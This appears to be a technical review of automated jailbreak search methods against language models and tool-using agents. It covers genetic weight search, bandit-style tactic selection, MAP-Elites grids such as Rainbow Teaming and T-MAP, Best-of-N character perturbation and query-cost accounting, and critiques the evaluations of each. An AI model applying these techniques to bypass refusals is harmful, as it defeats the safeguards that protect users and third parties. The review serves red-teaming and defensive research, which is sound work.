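The search stops when a reply scores at least 9 or the queries run out. The limit is 160, including those spent on seeds.

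The genetic algorithm changes only the weights, never the text. It stores one number z for each seed and converts these numbers into weights with the softmax function:

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax turns the numbers into positive weights that add up to one. For example, (1, 0, 0) becomes 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If a random change raises the second number to 1, the weights become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16.

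Three seeds have seven non-empty subsets. If two of the eight candidates survive each generation, each subset takes 20 queries, so all seven take 140, which uses every query left after the seeds. In the three single-seed subsets, the weight is always 1, so the genetic algorithm has nothing to adjust and each candidate is just another draft by the composing model.

### LASH's results on six models

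The table gives success rates in percent on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, as judged by a language model. FlipAttack applies a fixed transformation and does no search.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.4 nano | Average | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASH | 80 | 89 | 83 | 79 | 85 | 31 | 74.5 | 30 |
| TAP | 31 | 68 | 17 | 51 | 53 | 24 | 40.7 | 55 |
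| FlipAttack | 8 | 51 | 30 | 81 | 53 | 10 | 38.8 | – |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 7 | 50 | 38 | 40 | 62 | 12 | 34.8 | 36 |
| PAIR | 1 | 18 | 49 | 40 | 56 | 1 | 27.5 | 91 |

LASH has the highest success rate on five of the six models, and FlipAttack is slightly ahead on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GPT-5.4 nano, LASH succeeds on only 31% of requests, and its lead over TAP is seven requests out of 100, which could be due to chance. On two models, TAP succeeds less often than LASH but uses fewer queries, averaging 5 against LASH's 21 on Llama 3 and 11 against 28 on Gemini. LASH's average success rate varies by type of harm, from 90% for privacy to 48% for sexual content.

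The query counts may not be comparable, because the averages may treat failed searches differently. LASH averaged 30 queries, but about 25% of its searches failed, and if each of those had used all 160 queries, the failures alone would bring the average to 41. Either failed searches stopped early or the average leaves some of them out. TAP's average of 5 on Llama 3, where it failed on 32% of requests, is unclear in the same way. PAIR's average does seem to include failures, since it is 160 on GPT-5.4 nano, where PAIR almost never succeeded.

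The choice of judge also favours LASH. GPT-4o mini scores the replies both during LASH's search and in the final evaluation, with the same threshold of 9. LASH therefore keeps searching until a reply reaches the score it needs in the final evaluation from the same judge, as GASP did with its own judge.

Nafi and colleagues measured 49% for PAIR on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, much lower than the 88% that Chao and colleagues reported on the same benchmark against the 13-billion-parameter version, even though Nafi and colleagues allowed more queries. LASH's lead over PAIR depends on these particular conditions, but the gap doesn't show that the baseline was badly run, because the two studies used different judges as well as different models.

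### Do the weights matter, or does the composing model do the work?

The most direct evidence that the weights help comes from a version of LASH that gives every seed the same weight. On GPT-4o mini, this version succeeded on 24% of requests, compared with 85% for full LASH. The gap was smaller on the other models.

But changing the weights also gives LASH more attempts. The composing model writes a new prompt for each set of weights, and equal weights allow only one set per subset. Nafi and colleagues don't report how many prompts the equal-weight version could try. If it tried one per request, and each prompt had an independent 24% chance of success, at least one of seven tries would succeed 85% of the time. Some requests are harder than others, so reaching 85% would take more than seven tries, but LASH can make up to 140.

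The tests of search size have the same ambiguity, because each extra generation both improves the weights and adds attempts. Success on GPT-4o mini rose substantially as the search grew from little or no optimisation to two generations of eight candidates, but larger searches brought no consistent gain. On five of the six models, the whole attack averaged 18 to 28 queries, up to 20 of which were used for seeds. Many successes therefore probably came from the first eight random sets of weights, before the genetic algorithm had changed them.

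A fairer control would use the same number of queries but draw the weights at random each time. Another would keep the weights equal and have the composing model write a new draft for each query. Without these controls, it isn't clear that the composing model responds to the difference between weights such as 0.42 and 0.58. If the weights have little effect on its output, the genetic algorithm does little more than request new drafts.

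Replacing the composing model had little effect on the average success rate, which across five target models was 73.6% with GPT-4o mini and 72.0% with the open 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. On GPT-5.4 nano, however, the rate was 31% with GPT-4o mini and 16% with Qwen2.5, so the choice may matter more on harder targets. Both versions used the same weight search, so this test doesn't measure how much the search contributes.

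Nafi and colleagues provide better evidence that LASH does more than pick the best seed. They compared it with an ideal selector that succeeds whenever any seed does. LASH had a higher success rate on all six models, including 80% against 49% on Llama 2 and 83% against 65% on Vicuna. However, LASH could use up to 160 queries, compared with at most 20 for the selector.

The 49% is also puzzling. With up to 160 queries each, the three seed methods succeeded on 1%, 31% and 7% of requests against Llama 2, so together they could cover at most 39%, yet their weaker versions covered 49%. Success may vary a lot between runs, or the two tests may have scored replies differently.

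Nafi and colleagues also examined the target models' internal activations. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from these activations whether a prompt would succeed, and LASH's prompts usually scored higher than the others. Copying activations from a successful LASH prompt into the model while it processed a failed seed also raised the seed's score. They measured the probe's prediction rather than the model's reply, so the experiment doesn't show that the copied activations would have made the model comply.

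### Learning which instructions to combine

LASH starts over with each request. The method in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead learns from 10,000 attempts which combinations tend to work. It builds on WildTeaming, an earlier method that draws a harmful request and one or more tactics at random from large collections and tells an attacker language model to combine them into a prompt.

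The collections hold 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics. With two tactics per request, there are more than 8 trillion combinations. The main experiments use only one tactic, which leaves about 672 million, still far too many to try. On each attempt, the method works as follows:

1. It draws 500 combinations at random.
2. It describes each request and each tactic by an embedding compressed to 10 numbers, so a combination has 20.
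3. A neural network with 2,201 weights estimates each combination's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is.
4. Thompson sampling draws a score for each combination from these estimates and picks the highest.
5. The attacker model writes a prompt from the chosen combination, the target replies, and a safety classifier judges the exchange.
6. The network updates on the result. A combination that succeeded can't be used again.

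Blocking successful combinations forces the network to find similar ones instead of repeating itself. Zymet and colleagues tested a cautious setting, which explores widely, and an aggressive one, which concentrates on what has worked. The table gives the percentage of the 10,000 attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of different requests among those successes.

| Target model | Random combinations | Cautious setting | Aggressive setting |
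|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2 (2,408) | 36.3 (3,021) | 56.7 (2,613) |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8 (864) | 15.5 (1,321) | 45.0 (1,052) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3 (1,763) | 24.7 (2,240) | 55.8 (1,900) |

The aggressive setting more than doubled the success rate on every model, but most of the extra successes were on requests it had already broken. On Mistral, it produced 125% more successes than random combination but broke only 9% more distinct requests. The cautious setting had fewer successes but broke more distinct requests on all three models. Using three tactics also increased variety. With three tactics on Mistral, the aggressive setting broke 3,663 distinct requests, with slightly fewer successes in total.

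These percentages are shares of attempts, not of requests, so they can't be compared with LASH's. The method also chooses which request to make, so it can raise its success rate by moving to topics the target guards less well. In the aggressive setting, successful requests became more alike over time, and against Llama 3 70B they concentrated on medical and health topics. This narrowing is useful for finding a model's weak areas, but it means the gain doesn't come only from better combinations of request and tactic.

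Some of the learning carried over to other models. A network trained aggressively on Llama 3 70B succeeded on 55.5% of attempts against Mistral without further training, almost as many as one trained on Mistral. A network trained on Mistral succeeded on 25.4% of attempts against Llama 3, compared with 8.8% for random combinations and 45.0% for a network trained on Llama 3 itself.

The network learned faster and succeeded more often with embeddings from an encoder trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together than with standard BERT embeddings. It also learned faster when each embedding was compressed to 10 numbers rather than 50. Drawing more than 500 candidates or adding a layer to the network didn't help. The embedding results are evidence that nearby vectors have similar scores, at least when the search can choose the topic.

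A separate test on HarmBench fixed the request and let the trained network choose only the tactic, with up to 150 attempts for each of 400 requests. The network succeeded on 100% of requests against Mistral and 93.4% against Llama 3 70B. The best competing method, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 97.6% and 67.2%, but Zymet and colleagues took those figures from an earlier paper instead of running the attack themselves.

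This comparison didn't include random choice of tactics. With 150 independent attempts, a 1.8% chance of success per attempt is enough to reach 93.4%, so random choice might also have done well.

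## How do grid-based searches look for many different failures at once?

Searches that try to raise a single score, like those described so far, tend to settle on one kind of attack. They make new candidates by altering the ones that scored best, so after a few rounds most candidates resemble an early success. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this in an attacker language model that learned from a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. After 24 training updates, the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its value before training in three runs, while success at the first attempt had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

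In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), variety fell sooner when Tava left the target unchanged, to 0.50 after 12 updates compared with 0.89 when Tava also trained the target to refuse. This suggests that attackers don't lose variety only because the target's training leaves fewer attacks that work. Attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 points more often than those that resembled an earlier failure, so rewarding only success favors repeating similar attacks. Tava ran each condition only once.

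Searching close to an early success works for someone who needs one working prompt. It is less useful to a developer, because fifty rewordings of one trick reveal only one weakness, and training the model to refuse them may leave others in place. Quality-diversity search instead looks for a collection of solutions that each score well and differ in ways the user has chosen.

### MAP-Elites

Most quality-diversity searches for jailbreaks build on MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user picks a few features, divides each into categories or intervals, and crosses them to make a grid. Each cell holds the best solution found so far with that combination of features. The algorithm places some random solutions in the grid and then repeats four steps:

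1. Choose a filled cell at random.
2. Make an altered copy of its occupant.
3. Score the copy and work out which cell it belongs in.
4. Store the copy if that cell is empty or its occupant scores lower. Otherwise discard it.

Solutions compete only within a cell, so a strong attack in one cell can't displace a weaker one elsewhere.

Suppose a model refuses to give recipes, and a tester's grid has one cell for each combination of dish (cake or soup) and style (polite request or short story). The search starts with a polite request for a cake recipe, which scores 0.2, and a polite request for a soup recipe, which scores 0.1. It rewrites the cake request as a short story, which scores 0.7 and fills an empty cell. It then changes the dish in that story to soup, which scores 0.6 and fills the last cell. Finally, it rewrites the soup story as a polite request. This scores only 0.05, so the search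 discards it and keeps the earlier polite soup request.

| | Polite request | Short story |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Soup | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A search for the highest score would have kept rewording the cake story. The grid search also found the soup story, by altering a cake prompt. Mouret and Clune list this borrowing between cells among the method's advantages. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argued that the best solutions in different cells probably have much in common, which would explain why borrowing works. But they also noted that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations.

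Two numbers usually summarise a finished grid. Coverage is the share of cells that contain anything, which is 100% here. The QD-Score is the sum of the scores in all cells, which is 1.6. Coverage counts the two weak cells as well as the two strong ones, so Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, count separately the cells a search has visited and those in which it has found a verified failure. If a score above 0.5 counts as a failure of the model, the second figure is 50% here. (Neither figure limits how bad the worst unexplored cell might be.)

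The grid has few dimensions, but a cell usually fixes only the topic and style, so a free-form search still has to find the wording. Mouret and Clune point out that a program that could move directly from cell to cell wouldn't need MAP-Elites, because it could try every cell.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applies MAP-Elites to jailbreak search. Its grid crosses ten categories of risk with ten styles of attack. Unlike the basic algorithm, the method chooses the destination cell before rewriting a prompt, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 then rewrites a stored prompt to fit that cell, and a filter discards the result if it is too similar to the original. Prompts that pass the filter go to the target model. A judge model compares each reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt, and the program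 keeps the prompt that produced the more unsafe reply.

After 2,000 iterations, or 20 per cell, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts drew unsafe replies from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% did from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Two simpler versions did worse on Llama 2. One wrote each prompt from scratch, and the other altered prompts only within their own cells, so borrowing between cells helped.

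These percentages are shares of cells, not of requests. Like Zymet and colleagues' method, this one chooses its own requests, so it can favour those the model is least likely to refuse. Samvelyan and colleagues also generated 1,000 prompts for the 100 fixed requests of JailbreakBench. These succeeded on only 7 requests according to the benchmark's classifier, even with four replies per prompt, and on 41 according to Llama Guard, another safety classifier. PAIR, with the same prompt-writing model and 2,000 prompts, succeeded on 1 and 11 respectively, so Rainbow Teaming was clearly ahead, though far below 92%.

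The grid did not guarantee variety either. Without the similarity filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike. Their Self-BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search was filling many cells with light edits of the same effective prompts.

Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse 1,200 of the filtered prompts, which cut the success rate of 300 others from 92% to 0.3%. A new search against the retrained model still reached a 39% success rate.

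### Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes QDRT, a method that trains models to write prompts for a given cell. It crosses 14 risk categories with 11 styles to make 154 cells, and divides the styles among four copies of GPT-2, a small early language model. In each training step, QDRT picks a cell and one of the copies writes a prompt for it. The reward is the product of three numbers: the probability that the exchange belongs to the chosen risk category, the probability that the prompt has the chosen style, and the harmfulness of the reply. If these are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the reward is 0.36. A prompt that draws a harmful reply but doesn't fit the chosen cell therefore gets a low reward.

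The table gives QD-Scores, which can't exceed 154, with coverage in brackets. REINFORCE is an ordinary reinforcement learning method, and GFlowNets train a model to generate prompts with probability proportional to their reward.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDRT | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |
| GFlowNets | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
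| REINFORCE | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| Fine-tuning on examples labelled by cell | 64.0 (75%) | 66.3 (83%) | 101.1 (82%) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |

QDRT leads mainly because it fills more cells, not because its attacks are stronger. Its QD-Score per filled cell is 0.69 on Llama and 0.62 on Gemma, compared with 0.70 and 0.67 for GFlowNets. QDRT is higher on this measure only on Qwen, at 0.86 against 0.82. Much of the coverage doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, since fine-tuning on labelled examples already fills slightly more cells than GFlowNets do.

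The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is uneven because Rainbow Teaming started from raw benchmark prompts, while the trained attacker models started from prompts that PAIR had already improved. The evaluation could also favour QDRT, because it used the same kinds of labels as QDRT's training reward. When Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles, QDRT still outperformed GFlowNets and REINFORCE on all three targets. But they kept the original harmfulness scores, which came from the same classifier that supplied the training reward.

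### T-MAP and tool-using agents

*T-MAP* (2026) applies the idea to agents, which are language models that can use tools such as an email account or a code runner. An attack succeeds only if the agent completes the harmful task, so it doesn't count if the agent agrees but then hits an error. The grid has 64 cells, one for each combination of eight risk categories and eight styles.

In each iteration, the program picks a cell with a successful prompt and another cell to improve. A helper model analyses why the first prompt worked and why the second cell's prompt fell short. The program also records which tool calls have successfully followed which others. A language model then uses the analysis and this record to write a new prompt for the second cell.

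The main tests used GPT-5 mini as the agent in five environments: a code runner, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. Each method could try 300 prompts per environment, and the table averages the results over the 64 cells and five environments.

| Method | Harmful task completed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| T-MAP | 57.8% | 12.5% |
| Evolution between cells, modelled on Rainbow Teaming | 32.5% | 23.1% |
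| Refining each cell separately | 15.6% | 50.3% |
| Repeated new prompts | 10.0% | 63.1% |
| One prompt per cell | 1.9% | 87.8% |

Both methods that borrow between cells beat all three that don't, as in Rainbow Teaming. The Rainbow-style search got past most refusals, but many of its attacks ended in an error or an unfinished task. T-MAP's record of tool calls addresses this problem. Removing the record lowered the completion rate from 58% to 46%, and removing the analysis of earlier prompts lowered it to 50%.

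### Searching over labels alone

In the systems above, only the choice of cell is low-dimensional. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, searches over the labels themselves. Each attack pairs one of six strategies with one of six ways of encoding text, and fixed templates turn the pair into a prompt. There are 36 pairs, or 252 combinations with an optional second strategy. The grid has 216 cells, divided by strategy, encoding and prompt length.

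| Study | Cells | What produces the prompt | How much of the search is low-dimensional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | 100 | A language model rewriting stored prompts | The choice of cell |
| Wang and colleagues | 154 | Four trained language models | The choice of cell |
| *T-MAP* | 64 | A language model with feedback on tool use | The choice of cell |
| Mitra | 216 | Fixed templates | Nearly all of it |

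Mitra ran 30 generations of 30 attacks against each of three commercial models. A score of 1 means the model complied, and 0.4 means its reply was ambiguous. The best attacks scored 0.8 on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.4 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 1.0 on an open coding model without dedicated safety training. The searches filled 36 of the grid's 216 cells.

These results are weak evidence about jailbreaks. Mitra scored replies by checking them for a list of refusal phrases, and the request was a placeholder that named no particular harm, so a compliant reply might contain nothing dangerous. Mitra also tested no other method. The obvious baseline is to try all 36 pairs equally often, and 900 attacks are enough to try each one 25 times. Mouret and Clune's argument implies that a space this small doesn't need MAP-Elites. On Claude, no cell scored meaningfully better than any other, so the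 search had nothing to guide it.

### Measuring variety

A tester who wants varied failures also has to measure variety, and each common measure has a flaw. Embedding distance depends on the request as well as the trick, as *CoFiBreak* (2026) points out. Two stories that ask for different recipes may lie far apart even though they use the same trick. *AutoPI* (2026) reduces this problem by replacing the goal and any names with placeholders before measuring distance. Rewarding variety during training doesn't guarantee varied tricks, because an attacker can earn the reward with new wording. *PIPETTE* (2026) found that the reinforcement-learning attackers it studied could earn the reward while varying only a few strategies.

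Coverage avoids the problem of wording but can be circular. If the writer uses a list of styles to produce attacks and the judge uses the same list to label them, high coverage may only mean that the writer followed instructions. Coverage also rises with the number of attacks, so *AutoPI* compares methods at equal sample sizes.

For agents, a tester can count different actions instead of different texts. *T-MAP* found an average of 21.8 distinct sequences of tool calls that completed a harmful task, compared with 12.8 for the Rainbow-style search. That is 70% more, but T-MAP also completed the task in 78% more cells, so the extra sequences may be due only to its higher success rate.

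Search methods can rank in opposite orders depending on whether you count filled cells or harmful cells. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used a 25-by-25 grid whose axes measure how indirect a prompt is and how much authority it claims. Each method had 15,000 queries per model, and a cell counted as harmful if its score was above 0.5.

| Target model | MAP-Elites: cells filled | MAP-Elites: harmful cells | PAIR: cells filled | PAIR: harmful cells |
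|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63% | 370 | 61% | 291 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 146 | 63% | 73 |
| GPT-5 mini | 72% | 0 | 59% | 0 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled far more cells but found half as many harmful ones. On GPT-5 mini, MAP-Elites had its highest coverage but found no harmful cells. PAIR's wide spread is surprising because it optimizes a single score, though much of the variety may have come from the 100 varied prompts that started every search. The results also contain at least one error, since they list 173 harmful cells for GCG on Llama 3, where it filled only 45 cells.

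### Dropping the fixed grid

A fixed grid has no cell for a kind of attack its designer didn't list. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) instead use a program that groups similar prompts into "species" during the search and uses these species to choose which prompts to alter next.

They compared two ways of forming species. One admits a prompt if it is close to the group's best member. The other links close neighbours into chains, so the ends of a chain may have little in common. They tried each with two measures of similarity, embedding distance and a language model's estimate of whether two prompts imply each other. A fifth version used no species. Each version had ten runs of 2,000 prompts against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and a moderation model scored the replies from 0 to 1.

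| Version | Median score of the top 50 prompts | Median number of species |
|---|---|---|
| Chains, embedding distance | 0.80 | 55 |
| Chains, implication | 0.80 | 2 |
| Best member, embedding distance | 0.69 | 89 |
| Best member, implication | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| No species | 0.60 | – |

All four versions with species had higher medians than the one without, but results varied widely between runs. The 95% intervals for the advantage of chains over the best-member rule both include zero (−0.11 to 0.22 with embedding distance and −0.004 to 0.32 with implication), so there may be no real difference.

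The top 50 prompts still became more alike in every version, and having more species did not reliably keep them more varied. In the version with two species, chains joined unrelated topics into one large group. Its highest-scoring prompts included many rewordings of a few starting prompts, while chains based on embedding distance kept high-scoring species on about 20 topics. Shelar and Desell did not test a fixed grid under the same conditions, so it is unknown whether flexible groups find a wider range of failures than fixed cells.

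## How large are the query savings once all costs are counted?

A paper can report a low query count because its search needs few queries or because it leaves some queries out of the count. A fair comparison needs to account for five items.

| Line | What it includes | When the tester pays |
|---|---|---|
| Target queries | Every reply from the target during work on a request | On every request |
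| Learning and seeds | Target queries that train a selection rule or produce starting prompts | Once for learning, on every request for seeds |
| Judge calls | Every reply that the judge scores | On nearly every query |
| Helper-model tokens | Text that attacker models, encoders and prompt filters read and write | On nearly every query |
| One-off training | Computing time to train a prompt generator, or people's time to write templates | Once |

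The searches in earlier sections have different kinds of costs. Learning Shukla and colleagues' bandit rules took 9,036 queries, and each request then took one to five more. LASH averaged 30 queries per request, including up to 20 for seeds. GASP also requires fine-tuning a generator, and JSB's ten queries per request exclude its judge calls.

### Spreading the cost of learning

Suppose a tester spends 9,000 queries learning which rewordings get cake recipes out of a model that refuses to give them. After that, each request takes two queries. A free-form search needs no such learning but takes 20 queries per request.

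| Later requests | Learning queries per request | Total per request | Free-form search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 92 | 20 |
| 500 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 20 |

The learned search breaks even after 9,000 / (20 − 2) = 500 requests. A developer with thousands of test requests will pass that point, but someone who wants a single answer won't. If the provider changes the model after 300 requests, the tester may have to repeat the learning before breaking even.

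In published examples, the gap between reported and total queries can be much larger. Gohil (2025), in *Effective and Efficient Jailbreaks of Black-Box LLMs with Cross-Behavior Attacks*, lists an average of 8.51 queries per success for AutoDAN-Turbo on five Llama models, but notes that the method can use up to 360,000 queries on a target when its warm-up and learning stages are included. Spread over the 400 requests in HarmBench, that is 900 queries per request.

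### Judges and helper models

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, estimate the computation for one model call as twice the model's parameters times the number of tokens. One PAIR attempt then costs

2 · N_target · L_reply + 2 · N_judge · L_judge + 2 · N_attacker · L_attacker

where N is a number of parameters and L a number of tokens. In their experiments, the target wrote about 180 to 320 tokens per reply, while the judge read about 1,800 to 2,200. If the two models are the same size, judging a reply takes roughly eight times the computation of writing it, so a query count can leave out most of the work.

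Other studies count tokens. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) adds up the tokens used by the attacker, target and judge for each request, including hidden reasoning tokens if the provider reports their number. *SoK* (2026) counts the judge's tokens separately, per evaluation. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) uses the average number of tokens per query, which can make a search with many short queries appear to use few tokens.

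Some attacks save target queries by doing more work on a helper model. He et al. measured both for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table gives the query limit at which each attack first reached a given success rate, with the average number of attacker-model calls per request in brackets.

| Attack | 60% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 (17.5) | 4 (30.3) |
| TAP | 8 (16.6) | 89 (58.5) |
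| Rainbow Teaming | 11 (7.5) | 82 (20.0) |
| PAIR | 13 (7.1) | Not reached |

ReNeLLM has a language model rewrite the request, and a filter checks each rewrite before it goes to the target model. If the rewrite fails the check, the language model tries again, up to ten times. He et al. built a related attack without this check. Adding the check to their attack raised the average number of attacker calls per request from 7.0 to 19.0 and lowered the success rate from 81.0% to 77.6%.

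The best choice of attack depends on whether queries to the target are limited. An outsider with a limited account on a commercial service may be willing to make 17 calls to a local model to save 12 queries. A developer testing its own model has no such limit and may prefer PAIR.

Dollar prices put all the costs in one unit, but they depend on what the tester is trying to find. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding one reusable jailbreak that works on at least a set share of requests in a domain. For some models and domains, no candidate qualified, so the leaderboard gives only a lower bound of $14,200, with 95% confidence. That figure can't be compared with the cost of breaking requests one at a time, which can be very low, as the simplest baseline shows.

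### Best-of-N sampling

A search that learns from its queries should at least beat one that doesn't. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual baseline, Best-of-N sampling. This method makes random changes to the characters of a request, without using earlier results to choose them, and sends the result. It repeats this until the judge records a success or it has used N samples.

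With 10,000 samples per request, the method succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 samples, it succeeded on 50% against GPT-4o and 41% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People checked every reply that the judge had flagged. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of 100 samples on GPT-4o at $9, presumably for the whole set of requests.

With 500 samples, randomly changing the request raised the success rate to between 3.5 and 22 times that of resending it unchanged, depending on the model. Success also depended partly on luck, because a successful prompt worked only about 20% of the time when sent again, so a tester who wants a reliable prompt would have to keep searching after the first success.

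The success rates roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

The two figures for Claude imply that b is about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in samples then cuts −log(ASR) by about 47%, which gives a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 samples. Raising the success rate from 41% to 62% takes up to 900 more queries on each remaining request, and raising it to 78% takes up to another 9,000. When Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 samples, it predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text.

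Progress slows because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the requests are for cake recipes and half are for soup recipes. Each sample has a 10% chance of success on a cake request and a 0.1% chance on a soup request. After 100 samples per request, nearly all the cake requests have succeeded but only about 10% of the soup requests, for a total of 55%. If every request had the average chance of 5.05% per sample, the total would be 99%.

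*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this spread with a Beta distribution. Using 100 samples per request, Feng, Liu and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 samples to within two percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simple baseline. On GPT-4.1 mini, they found that random changes at first succeeded less often than another attack, ADV-LLM, but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt.

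Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In his model, fewer requests are extremely hard than the power law implies, and the exponent drifts as N grows. Failures then disappear faster than any fixed power law predicts, so a forecast from small samples would understate the risk. This fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that their forecasts were consistently too low for the models they broke most often. However, Biroli tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to their input embeddings, which a black-box searcher can't do.

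### What a structured search has to beat

He et al. repeated Best-of-N sampling with a different judge and a temperature of zero. It succeeded on 54.5% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o within 100 queries, close to the original 50%. They also compared it with seven attacks that all used the same attacker model, under the same judge and query limits. The table gives average success rates (%) on JailbreakBench for six of these attacks across five target models.

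| Attack | 1 query | 5 queries | 10 queries | 30 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4 | 83.8 | 92.4 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| TAP | 16.4 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| Best-of-N | 9.2 | 27.2 | 38.4 | 59.6 | 78.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8 | 26.6 | 34.4 | 44.6 | 60.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2 | 24.4 | 33.4 | 55.0 | 77.2 |
| PAIR | 0.8 | 29.8 | 36.8 | 43.0 | 54.4 |

With a limit of 100 queries, random changes beat every attack in the table except ReNeLLM, and they needed no attacker model. AutoDAN-Turbo did worse here than under its own paper's method of counting queries, partly because He and colleagues counted its warm-up queries toward the limit.

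A short list of known attacks is an even harder baseline to beat. Eight fixed templates, tried in order, succeeded on 91.2% of the same requests with at most eight queries per request. A structured search that succeeds on 80% of requests in 20 queries on these models therefore saves no queries compared with the templates, even if PAIR would have needed 60.

Both baselines were much weaker on newer models. The eight templates succeeded on 33% of requests on GPT-5, 11% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Best-of-N with 20 queries succeeded on 7%, 2% and 12%, respectively. A fair comparison requires running the baselines on the same target as the search method, because results from older models can make them look too strong or too weak.

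### Savings without a small search space

Several recent methods report large savings while still searching over free text or individual tokens.

*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) adapts fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs, to jailbreak search. A local open-weight model estimates which words in a prompt contribute most to a refusal, and an attacker model rewrites those parts. If every variant fails, the local model estimates how close each one is to being accepted, and the program makes more variants of the closest.

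On Gemma 7B, this method reached 90% success with 18 queries per request, while the best competitor needed 62. With 25 queries, it succeeded on 84% of requests against GPT-4o and 80.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 61.5% and 28% for PAIR. These counts cover only queries to the target. Every variant also requires running the attacker model and the local model, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation.

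Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, get graded feedback from the target itself. Their program randomly changes part of a suffix, asks the target whether the old or new version is more likely to get a certain kind of reply, and keeps the one the target picks. Asking for ratings didn't work because, in their test on images, the ratings clustered at a few values such as 0, 5 and 95. Comparisons were more accurate, and they guide the search even while the target is still refusing the request, when the searches in earlier sections had the least feedback.

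Starting from a strong handwritten template and limited to 200 queries, the method succeeded on all 50 test requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 12.5 queries on average. When it started from a random suffix, success fell to 78% and the average rose to 27.9 queries. The work of writing the template should therefore be counted as one-off effort. The method also fails when the target won't make the comparison, as with GPT-4o mini.

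Gohil's cross-behaviour attack saves queries by reusing stories that worked on other requests. A language model writes 20 seed stories once. For each attempt, the program picks a request that has not yet succeeded and one of the stories, favouring those that have worked before, then replaces some of the story's words with synonyms. Choosing a story is a search over a short list, similar to the bandit methods, and the synonyms vary the text without an attacker model. On the five Llama models, Gohil reports an average of 3.42 queries per success, compared with 59 for TAP and 64 for PAIR.

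General-purpose prompt optimisers can also search for jailbreaks. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) used three optimisers from DSPy, a library for improving prompts on ordinary tasks, to maximise a danger score that GPT-5.1 assigned on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score for Qwen 3 8B rose from 0.09 to 0.79, but an average score can't be converted into a success rate or a number of queries per success.

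### Why published counts are rarely comparable

How failed searches are counted can change the reported number of queries more than an improvement in the method does. Against Claude Sonnet 4, Zhang and colleagues report 40% success and an average of 79.3 queries. If the 60% of searches that failed had each used all 200 queries, they alone would have brought the average across all searches to 120, so this count has the same ambiguity as LASH's.

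Gohil's figures cover only successes. He allowed 4,000 queries in total for all 400 requests, and the program kept retrying the requests it had not yet broken. The table's last column assumes that the published averages exclude failed searches and that those searches used their full allowance.

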